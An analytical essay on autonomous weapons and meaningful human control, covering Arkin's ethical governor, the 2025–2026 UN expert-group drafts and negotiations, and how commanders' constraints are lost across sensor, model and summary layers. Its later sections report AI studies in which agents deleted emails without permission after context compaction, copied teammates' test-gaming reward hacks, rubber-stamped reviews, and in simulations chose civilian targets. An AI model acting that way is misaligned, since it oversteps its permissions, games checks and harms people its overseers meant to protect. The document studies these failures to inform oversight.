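*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion prototype that advises people about their responsibility before a mission. Arkin's design therefore still requires someone to be responsible for the strike.

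The governor was a research prototype that the laboratory tested in simulation, with an imaginary drone and invented figures for the drone's weapons. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings and approved the strike, although people in the taxi might die.

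These tests show that written rules can restrain a simulated weapon. They don't show that a real weapon could identify its targets, because the laboratory assumed that future systems could distinguish them accurately. The funeral played no part in the first result, so the rule would not have protected the same soldiers if they had been burying a comrade in an open field. In the second test, the table allowed a low level of civilian harm for a target ranked two out of five in importance. Whoever filled in the table had therefore judged deaths like those of the taxi passengers acceptable before the situation arose. Article 36 argues that no formula can make that judgement.

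Researchers have since built on the idea. In a 2017 chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on undersea vehicles that check their missions against ethical rules and stay out of forbidden areas. British researchers used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, to check software that chooses the most ethical plan available to an uncrewed civilian aircraft. A team in Bristol tested small humanoid robots that predict the consequences of their actions. Arkin's own group adapted the governor for a robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease get along with their carers. He judged in 2017 that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away". When Hyman, a science writer, asked whether the Pentagon meant to use the governor, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and get little or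 no feedback.

### Results against decisions

Schwarz, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, replies that people can show mercy to an enemy they could legally kill. Programmers could write rules that spare some enemies, but only in situations they had foreseen. Amoroso and Tamburrini's warning that a good average can hide disastrous mistakes matters for civilians too. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes a middle position, supporting a ban on weapons with the human out of the loop but accepting that some with a human on the loop may be permissible under restrictive conditions.

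Arkin's proposal is narrower than his general argument suggests. In a debate in *Communications of the ACM*, he recommends autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances, including high-intensity wars between states and specialised missions such as countering snipers, guarding the border between the two Koreas and clearing rooms. Clearing rooms is a surprising choice, because a weapon might find a family or a soldier trying to surrender inside.

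A fair test would put soldiers and machines in the same situations, including encounters with wounded soldiers, surrendering troops and enemies who try to deceive them, and count the wrongful attacks. If machines consistently made fewer, Arkin would have a strong case on safety. Defenders of human control would then have to rely more on arguments about dignity and responsibility, which don't depend on error rates. If machines made fewer mistakes overall but also fired where almost any soldier would have held back, it might be better to let either the machine or a person refuse to fire.

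## What states have agreed about human control

Governments have argued over these views mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and later passed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts.

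The group's early texts said little about human control. Eleven guiding principles from 2019 state that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The 2023 report, summarised by Robotic Warfare Blog (2023), confirms that international humanitarian law applies in full and that states must not use autonomous weapons that can't comply with it. Neither text specifies how much control a person must have over a particular strike.

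The parties then asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired this work and revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. In 2025 he asked delegations about the main dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. His drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was compatible with either answer.

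### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, says that such judgement and control "is needed" to make the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful, and that states "should" ensure it through five measures, among others. The group had reached only provisional consensus on this text.

The first measure is a responsible *chain of command and control*. A human in that chain must assess the legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and must give due regard to ethical considerations. For the search by the river, the officer or a superior would have to think about what the weapon might hit. The draft does not specify when this assessment must happen, so one made at nine o'clock could cover a strike at eleven.

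The people responsible must also be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, which includes limiting the scale of the operation. The draft mentions limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself, but sets no maximum for any of them. Supporters of distributed control rely on the same limits.

Under the third measure, the weapon must not be able to make *significant changes to its mission parameters* without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If the officer approved a search for military trucks along one road, the software could not add buses to the target profile or move on to the next valley. It could presumably still choose its own route. The word "significant" leaves smaller changes open to dispute, such as a slightly lower threshold for classifying a shape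 as a truck.

The fourth measure is *deactivation*. People must be able to switch the weapon off in time, "and/or" the weapon must have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. The "and/or" means that a munition nobody can recall would comply if it shut itself down after two hours. The officer could then learn that refugees had reached the road but be unable to stop the search.

Finally, states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". The ICRC takes the term to mean objects that are military by nature, which would rule out targeting a requisitioned truck. The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction.

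These measures fit the view that control lies in the whole chain of command better than the view that a person must judge each attack. A commander could carry out all five before launch, and none requires anyone to consider the specific target the weapon finds. Another part of the draft calls for human judgement and control throughout the weapon's life cycle, along with testing, training and steps to counter automation bias.

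### The order of the words

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The July draft referred to "human judgement and control" and, according to Norway, made clear that this did not necessarily mean constant direct control. Delegations spent much of 1 September discussing the chair's suggestion to reverse the phrase to "control and human judgment". The machine-generated transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show why the order mattered to them.

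Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase was easy to read as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation. In its view, people could exercise judgement when designing the weapon, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control that may be required. Pakistan objected that only people set the search area, the time limit and the target profile, and that dropping "human" before "control" would suggest that a machine could control itself.

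The next sentence of the chair's draft, which mattered more, let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's expected effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan warned that a commander could make this determination in good faith before launch and so satisfy the requirement, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty of constant care towards civilians may require a new assessment when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite concern, that the sentence might require a human determination for every use.

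Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, which is impossible when an air-defence system has only seconds to respond. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement.

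Ireland's proposal comes close to the tracking condition. A radar munition that could not respond to news of a truce would probably fail it, even if the commander had judged the launch carefully. Norway's reading also deals with much of Singapore's objection, because the crew of a ship under missile attack rarely has a new legal judgement to make in the last seconds. But for a nine-hour search over land, the proposal would in practice require a working data link or a substitute for one.

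The ICRC's delegate took a position between the two sides, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

The adopted report includes the reversed phrase. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text hours before the adoption. It understood references to control and human judgement as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read every "must" in the text as reflecting only a state's existing obligations.

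### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, qualities that the December draft does not name. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does this consistently. It is explainable if people can understand why it produced a result. Traceability was harder to define than the other three qualities.

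The United Nations transcript of 2 September records a disagreement over the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. Several states, including the United Arab Emirates, had asked how predictable and reliable a weapon had to be. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before these words. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such technology, thought the requirement was common sense, since any responsible user would want both qualities.

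Britain pointed out that "traceable" might mislead people. They could take it to mean that a weapon's action leads back to an accountable person, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, but engineers generally use it to mean that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. Britain preferred to refer only to explainability.

A delegate from Utrecht University suggested how the text could preserve the substance of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability if states could not agree on those words. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covered predictability. The provisions on testing and biased data covered much of reliability, and those on understanding the weapon covered explainability. The rest of the text covered traceability least, so the delegate proposed that states keep operational logs that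 let them review how a weapon had functioned.

The wording changed as follows:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictability | No use of the term, but a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Required, with the same ban | No reference |
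| Reliability | No use of the term, but testing and evaluation | Required, with testing in realistic and variable environments | No reference |
| Traceability | No use of the term, but internal investigation of incidents | Required | No reference |
| Explainability | No use of the term, but understandable interfaces and training | Required | No reference |

The four terms disappeared in stages. The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Peru still praised the draft's requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, but Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing. Norway called the revised draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned against weakening it further.

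By then, that draft no longer contained a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, the chair told delegations that some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The alternative, "should", risked weakening existing obligations.

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the final version omits the four terms and the references to ethical considerations and to design and development. The organization also says that the final version covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general. The chair later described the scope slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had argued on 1 September that such wording would include human rights law as far as it applies in war.

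The loss of "predictable" may matter less than it seems, because existing law already demands some predictability. Commanders cannot judge proportionality without some idea of what a weapon will do. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting at which the chair also said the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The loss of traceability is more serious, because an army needs records to investigate a strike properly, and a duty to investigate does not guarantee that it has kept them.

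### The last hours of the talks

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained on the record that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute. During the session, Le Poidevin had reported for Reuters that two unnamed diplomatic sources attributed late changes and deletions to the United States and Russia.

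The Washington Post published a fuller account on 26 September. It cited documents it had reviewed and three unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours and deleted the requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

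凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, describes a closed meeting with UN cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes to the text. Several deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

The description of the closed meeting depends on the Post's unnamed sources and documents. Human Rights Watch also lists the deletions, except for the human review of targets. The closest provision in the December draft calls for a human to assess legal obligations, which is weaker than checking each target that software selects, so the phrase "human review" may make the deleted text sound stricter than it was.

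### Which parts make up the weapon

The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, the chair explained that a system's capability matters, regardless of its intended use. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. The search by the river falls within the definition because the officer approved only a category of truck.

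Writing for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari criticises the words "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser and can cover a network whose nodes swap roles, so the parts that make up "the weapon" may change from one engagement to the next.

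The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same thing and avoided a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts this, and adds that the emphasis on capability widens the definition further. A sensor might count as part of a weapon system merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to carry out a weapons review of equipment that is not a weapon.

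Sari's point raises a practical problem for human control. Suppose a drone spots a truck, software at a command post confirms the target, and a loitering munition strikes it. Ten minutes later, another munition of the same type receives its target from a different drone and another company's software. An officer who understood the first combination may not understand the second, and tests of one may reveal little about the other.

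The old wording might have handled this case even less well. If any of six drones can supply the image, the munition does not need any particular one, so a government could argue that all six fall outside the definition. The new wording makes that argument harder, but states still have to work out how to review and control a weapon whose parts keep changing.

### The November Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Support for negotiating a treaty had been growing. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 per cent).

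Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, puts the number of states that wanted a new law higher, at more than 100. The counts probably differ because a state can favour new law without endorsing negotiations on this particular text. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the effort and wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

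Supporters argued that autonomous weapons raise new problems and that armies are adopting them quickly. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules, states would interpret the law in many different ways and so undermine it. It saw no use in another mandate for discussion, because the group had already talked for ten years and would not resolve its remaining differences without a definite goal.

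Russia told the same meeting that international law already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce the harm of war. It called human control important for complying with the law, but thought each state should decide what form the control takes. Under that position, a commitment to human control would constrain states little, because each could approve its own arrangements, whatever they were.

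The United States also holds that existing law is enough. In the September talks, it proposed wording that tied the rules to the law applicable in armed conflict, and it wanted people to weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available to them. Israel said the United States shared its view that the measures of control were tools for particular circumstances, which states need not apply every time. Israel also considered existing law sufficient, and Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

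The opponents are right that much of the September text repeats existing law. But if it did only that, they would lose little by accepting a treaty based on it. Their resistance suggests that they expect the text to restrict them, or fear that other governments and courts will later interpret it more broadly.

Overnight talks at the Review Conference collapsed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny. The conference then settled for a much weaker mandate, under which states will try to agree by consensus on an instrument that, according to the Guardian, "may not carry any legal obligations". The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty or a political document.

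Because the new mandate also requires consensus, Russia or any other party can keep the instrument from becoming binding. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind countries that did not join, and Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive.

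## Whether human reasons survive many technical layers

Even if a treaty requires human control and a commander gives the right orders, a weapon might still hit people the commander meant to spare. Staff, sensors and programs turn the orders into labels, scores, lists and files before they reach the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a weapon to keep responding to human reasons however many of these layers there are. Whether it can depends on what each layer passes on to the next.

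### One instruction on its way to a strike

Suppose the commander by the river adds to the order to attack supply trucks, "Spare this vehicle if it carries wounded." The law protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, and nobody in the chain objects. The enemy moves some of its wounded in marked ambulances and others in supply trucks that would otherwise return empty from the front.

Engineers first have to fit the instruction into the weapon's target profile, but a camera above a truck with a canvas roof can't detect people lying on stretchers inside. So the engineers must either leave the condition out or replace it with something measurable.

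The obvious proxy is the red cross. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard object detector finding the emblem on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A rule based on the emblem would protect the ambulances if the paint was clean and visible from above. But *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most people whom the law protects carry no emblem, so a weapon would have to recognise them by their condition. The software's rule is now "spare vehicles with a red cross", which would not protect a supply truck carrying wounded people on stretchers.

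A threshold can remove some of the remaining protection. Suppose the detector gives a muddy mark on an ambulance a score of 0.58 for "red cross", and the software reports only scores above 0.6. The officer sees "military truck" and can't tell that the "red cross" score was just below the threshold. Someone may have chosen 0.6 for a good reason, such as to reduce false alarms from red tarpaulins.

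Then a language model condenses the intelligence reports. One report reads "supply trucks on the east road, some probably returning with casualties", and the summary reads "supply trucks on the east road". This loss is typical; according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exceptions to general rules are among the first things such compression discards.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often summaries drop instructions of this kind. They asked an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software condensed the conversation to save space. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a larger set of tests, the summarising programs kept 17 per cent of such constraints on average, with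 results ranging from none to 98 per cent depending on the program and the material. The commander's instruction is the same kind of constraint. The task makes sense without it, so a reader of the summary has no reason to suspect an omission.

An update can change the result even when the order stays the same. Suppose the supplier retrains the recognition model to find camouflaged trucks. The new version is more accurate overall but gives muddy red crosses lower scores, so the system misses more ambulances at the old threshold of 0.6.

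Finally, the weapon hits a truck carrying wounded soldiers, though nobody in the chain decided to attack the wounded. A drone photographs the burning wreck, and the software records a successful strike on a supply vehicle. A hospital across the river may know who was in the truck, but that information doesn't reach the targeting staff, who use the same profile the next day.

### How small losses add up

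Suppose that five layers must each preserve the distinction between trucks carrying wounded people and trucks that are not, and that each layer usually succeeds. The figures below are invented.

| Layer | Chance that it keeps the distinction | Chance that the distinction has survived so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 98% | 98.0% |
| Recognition model | 97% | 95.1% |
| Language-model summary | 95% | 90.3% |
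| Data link | 99% | 89.4% |
| Onboard guidance | 96% | 85.8% |

If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is the product of their separate chances:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86

About 14 of every 100 vehicles carrying wounded would lose their protection, even though no layer fails more than 5 per cent of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each of five equally reliable layers would need to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

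Layers often fail together, however, because the same mud or darkness affects several of them. The five failure rates add up to 15 per cent. If no two layers fail on the same vehicle, the distinction survives 85 per cent of the time. If the weakest layer fails on every vehicle that any other layer gets wrong, the distinction survives 95 per cent of the time. An army that has measured each layer's failure rate in realistic conditions, but doesn't know how the failures are linked, can therefore guarantee only 85 per cent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) pursues this kind of guarantee for chains of AI agents, and notes that knowing failures are correlated isn't enough to determine what reliability to certify.

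Shared errors thus improve the average in a chain where every layer must succeed, but they also concentrate failures on particular victims. Suppose 90 per cent of the vehicles carrying wounded are marked ambulances, which the chain spares 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are unmarked trucks, which it spares 5 per cent of the time. The average is again 86 per cent, yet the wounded in the unmarked trucks have almost no protection. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), a study of how AI agents lose evidence, similarly argues that losses depend on how the rule for cutting material fits the shape of the data, so they aren't random.

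Rare targets cause a different problem. Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. It detects 90 per cent of the real ones and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others:

- 0.90 × 50 = 45 correct nominations
- 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 false nominations
- 45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49 per cent correct

Just over half the objects on the target list shouldn't be there, even though both error rates sound low, because there are 19 times as many harmless objects as targets. A higher threshold would mean fewer mistakes but more missed targets. If it cut detection to 70 per cent and false alarms to 1 per cent, the list would contain 35 real targets and about 10 mistakes, and the software would miss 15 targets. Whoever sets the threshold, even if it is an engineer, is making a moral decision about how many mistaken nominations to accept for each target found.

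### When a check repeats the mistake

Adding a second program to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. If the second has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first's, both programs accept about 40 real targets and only 2 false ones, so about 94 per cent of the list is correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, the list stays 49 per cent correct.

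Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two independent checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent will both fail 0.5 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average Gorbett and colleagues found between language models' answers, they will both fail 2.1 per cent of the time. The maximum is 5 per cent, when the weaker checker makes every mistake the better one makes. In the example with 1,000 objects, a correlation of 0.25 would leave about 42 real targets and 14 false ones on the list, so 75 per cent of the list would be correct.

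Buying the second program from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so they may be less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

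Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't show how often a whole group will fail together, so an army that has only compared its checkers two at a time doesn't know how often all of them will miss the same truck.

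People may be better checks because their mistakes differ more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But this advantage could disappear if everyone reads the same summary. The AI measurements also all come from language models that answer questions. Two vision programs trained on the same photographs might well share errors too, but their makers would have to measure that.

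### What a reviewer cannot get back

There is a mathematical limit on how much a later layer can repair. Let X be the fact that matters, here whether a truck carries wounded. Let Y be the output of an early layer, such as the recognition model's label, and Z the output of a later one, such as the text on the officer's screen. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which means that no processing of Y can produce information about X that Y didn't contain.

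Suppose one truck in ten carries wounded people, and the recognition model labels every truck "military truck". The label then contains no information about which trucks those are, and neither does anything derived from it, such as a better summary or the output of a second program that reads the same label. An officer who studies the screen for an hour still faces a one in ten chance that any given truck carries wounded people.

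The result is different if the officer has another source, A, that reaches them without passing through the recognition model:

I(X; Z, A) ≥ I(X; Z)

The officer gains something whenever A reveals more about X than Z does. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies both inequalities to groups of language models that discuss a question over several rounds. The discussion can't add evidence about the world, but a source with direct access to the original evidence can. For the officer, that source might be a scout who saw stretchers going into the truck, or the news that a field hospital began evacuating at ten. Raw video helps less, because neither a person nor software can see the wounded under a closed canvas roof.

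The inequality limits how much information is available, not how well anyone uses it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) accepts that several models in sequence may do better than one that handles a long text badly, even though they can't have more information than the original text contains. Similarly, an officer with four minutes may decide better from a good summary than from forty pages. An officer who can't tell which trucks carry wounded can also decide that a one-in-ten risk is too high and hold fire on all of them. That spares the wounded but gives up the attack on the supplies.

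Experiments with language models show that information can be lost between stages of a task, and that restoring it partly recovers performance. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split maths problems into four stages, with each stage seeing only the output of the one before. In the worst case, the model Gemma 3 12B solved 15 per cent of the problems this way, compared with 55.5 per cent when each stage could also see the original problem and 79.5 per cent when it did everything in one step. On a second set of problems, adding filler text instead of the original problem brought no improvement, so the missing information mattered, not the length of the text.

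Bu and colleagues also tested where to supply the original if only one stage could have it. For all seven models, supplying it just after the stage that lost information worked better than supplying it just before. In a targeting chain, this suggests giving the original images and reports to the officer who reads the summary, as well as to the analysts whose work goes into it.

Rewriting the output for a human reader doesn't restore lost details. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 successive calls to a language model, each asking it to share the important parts. On average, 8.7 of 26 details survived, and hedges and evidence disappeared much faster than names. A final instruction to write for a human reader raised the average only to 8.8. Worse, people rated texts that had gone through such chains as more credible than the originals.

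A targeting chain has far fewer than 100 steps, and the instruction encouraged omissions. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told models to pass on everything. A strong model kept at least 97 per cent of the facts after six steps, while a small one kept between 61 and 82 per cent, depending on the format. Strong models told to pass on everything can therefore prevent most of the loss. But when Zeng planted a wrong name halfway through the small model's chain, it was still there at the end in 83 to 100 per cent of cases. Better relaying would therefore pass the label "military truck" to the officer unchanged even when it was wrong.

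### Five people who each understand one part

Tracing depends on someone understanding the weapon, but in a long chain the necessary knowledge may exist without any one person having all of it:

| Person | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The training images include hardly any trucks carrying wounded | Where the army will use the model |
| Integrator, who connects the programs | The software hides scores below 0.6 | That a hidden score could mean an ambulance |
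| Tester | The system spared clean, marked ambulances on a test range | That the enemy also uses unmarked trucks |
| Commander | Wounded soldiers leave the front in supply trucks | That the software can't recognise them |
| Operator | The screen shows a military truck inside the search area | What the earlier layers left out |

Together, these five people could have foreseen the strike on the wounded, so this is the problem of many hands rather than the problem Andreas Matthias worried about, in which a learning machine behaves unpredictably. Everyone contributed something small, and each can reasonably point to someone who knew what they didn't. The operator is closest to the strike but may be the least to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more morally, as when the operator can abort the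 attack but can't change the threshold.

Teams of AI agents can fail in a similar way. *Global Coherence* (2026) analyses cases in which the team is wrong even though every agent is right about what it has seen. Varying how the models reasoned didn't remove these failures, but making one part of the system responsible for the missing information did.

An army could do the equivalent by appointing someone to answer for the whole assembled chain. That person would need the authority to demand from each supplier a list of what its product can't distinguish. In this case, the line "not tested on unmarked vehicles carrying wounded" would have been enough. A commander who read it and knew how the enemy moved its casualties would understand the danger, and would be responsible if they went ahead.

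The arrangement has weaknesses. A supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, and each update can make the supplier's list out of date. If the person in charge lacks the time or access to find out what the layers do, the army has only chosen in advance whom to blame unfairly.

### Failures that appear only in combination

Even complete knowledge of each part may not be enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two systems, each unable to reach a forbidden result alone, can sometimes reach it together by combining their abilities. For example, one program might track vehicles leaving a hospital in order to protect them, while another sends munitions to any convoy that appears on a shared map. Each is acceptable on its own, but if someone connects them, the second could attack the vehicles that the first was meant to protect.

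In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in AI agents whose memory, instructions and tools change over time. In one of their illustrations, one update adds Bob to a group that may use certain bank accounts, and another lets the group use a new account. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to an account he shouldn't have. Among the pairs they tested, all made up of updates that were safe separately, they found 43 that were unsafe together. The rate was 14 per cent on one benchmark and 1.5 per cent on another. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe.

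This is a problem for anyone who tests weapons part by part. An army with six types of drone, four versions of its targeting software and five types of munition has 120 possible combinations, and the number rises with each new version. In the networks Aurel Sari discussed for EJIL: Talk!, parts swap roles during an operation, which could produce a combination that nobody has tested.

Splitting up a task can also cause its moral limits to get lost. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on writing business proposals or software. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Managing agents divided up the work, and constraints they didn't write into the smaller tasks tended to drop out. Reviewing agents often ran the existing tests and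 approved the result. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly closed in two of the three settings but stayed the same in the third. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two GPT models they tested, so the problem isn't a general law, but it is a risk to check for.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents running one OpenAI model broke the rules 7 per cent of the time when working alone, and 94 per cent of the time after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 cases where a cheat was visible. Testing the OpenAI model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team where a cheat has already been accepted.

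How much of this applies to weapons depends on the layer. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. The multiplication of losses and the data-processing inequality hold for any chain that meets their assumptions, but the measured rates don't carry over to weapons because they come from emails, maths problems, office work and code. The findings on imitation don't apply to a vision program aboard a munition, which has no teammates' work to imitate. The findings on summaries and divided tasks are most relevant to headquarters, where language models may summarise reports or help build target lists.

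In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), language models acted as commanders in simulated conflicts, and every model chose some civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The models are more than a year old and no human officers reviewed their choices, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current system would perform under supervision. The study still shows that a model can give fluent military advice without reliably applying the rule of distinction.

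*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes further and argues that some agents based on language models are fundamentally unsuitable for targeting. Its examples include agents that fuse data, because they interpret the evidence before any person sees it and leave human judgement with little effect. The experiments support part of this argument, since an officer can't assess evidence that an agent has silently left out. But giving the officer the original evidence might still solve the problem, and the experiments don't rule this out.

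The research does support a change in how armies test these systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as their users will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to consider failures that spread through components from a shared supplier. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting an agent after any update to its software. Retesting is hard in a war where engineers change the software every week, but the muddy ambulance example shows the danger of skipping it.

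### What could save the truck

Engineers and commanders can protect the commander's instruction in several ways. Each helps prevent some of the losses described above, but the unmarked truck is a hard case for all of them.

#### Fixed limits in the last layer

The onboard program can refuse to strike outside a set area, after a set time or near a listed hospital, whatever the earlier layers send. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposed a "forbidden" rule of this kind inside the weapon. Such a limit is strong because it doesn't have to pass through a summary or a ranking program. Wang and colleagues got a similar benefit by storing constraints separately and adding them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90 per cent of the constraints.

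Preserving an instruction doesn't guarantee that a language model will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction about emails after the summary, the agent still deleted some in 13 of 100 sessions. The final limit on a weapon should therefore be simple code that blocks the strike, rather than an instruction that a model must interpret.

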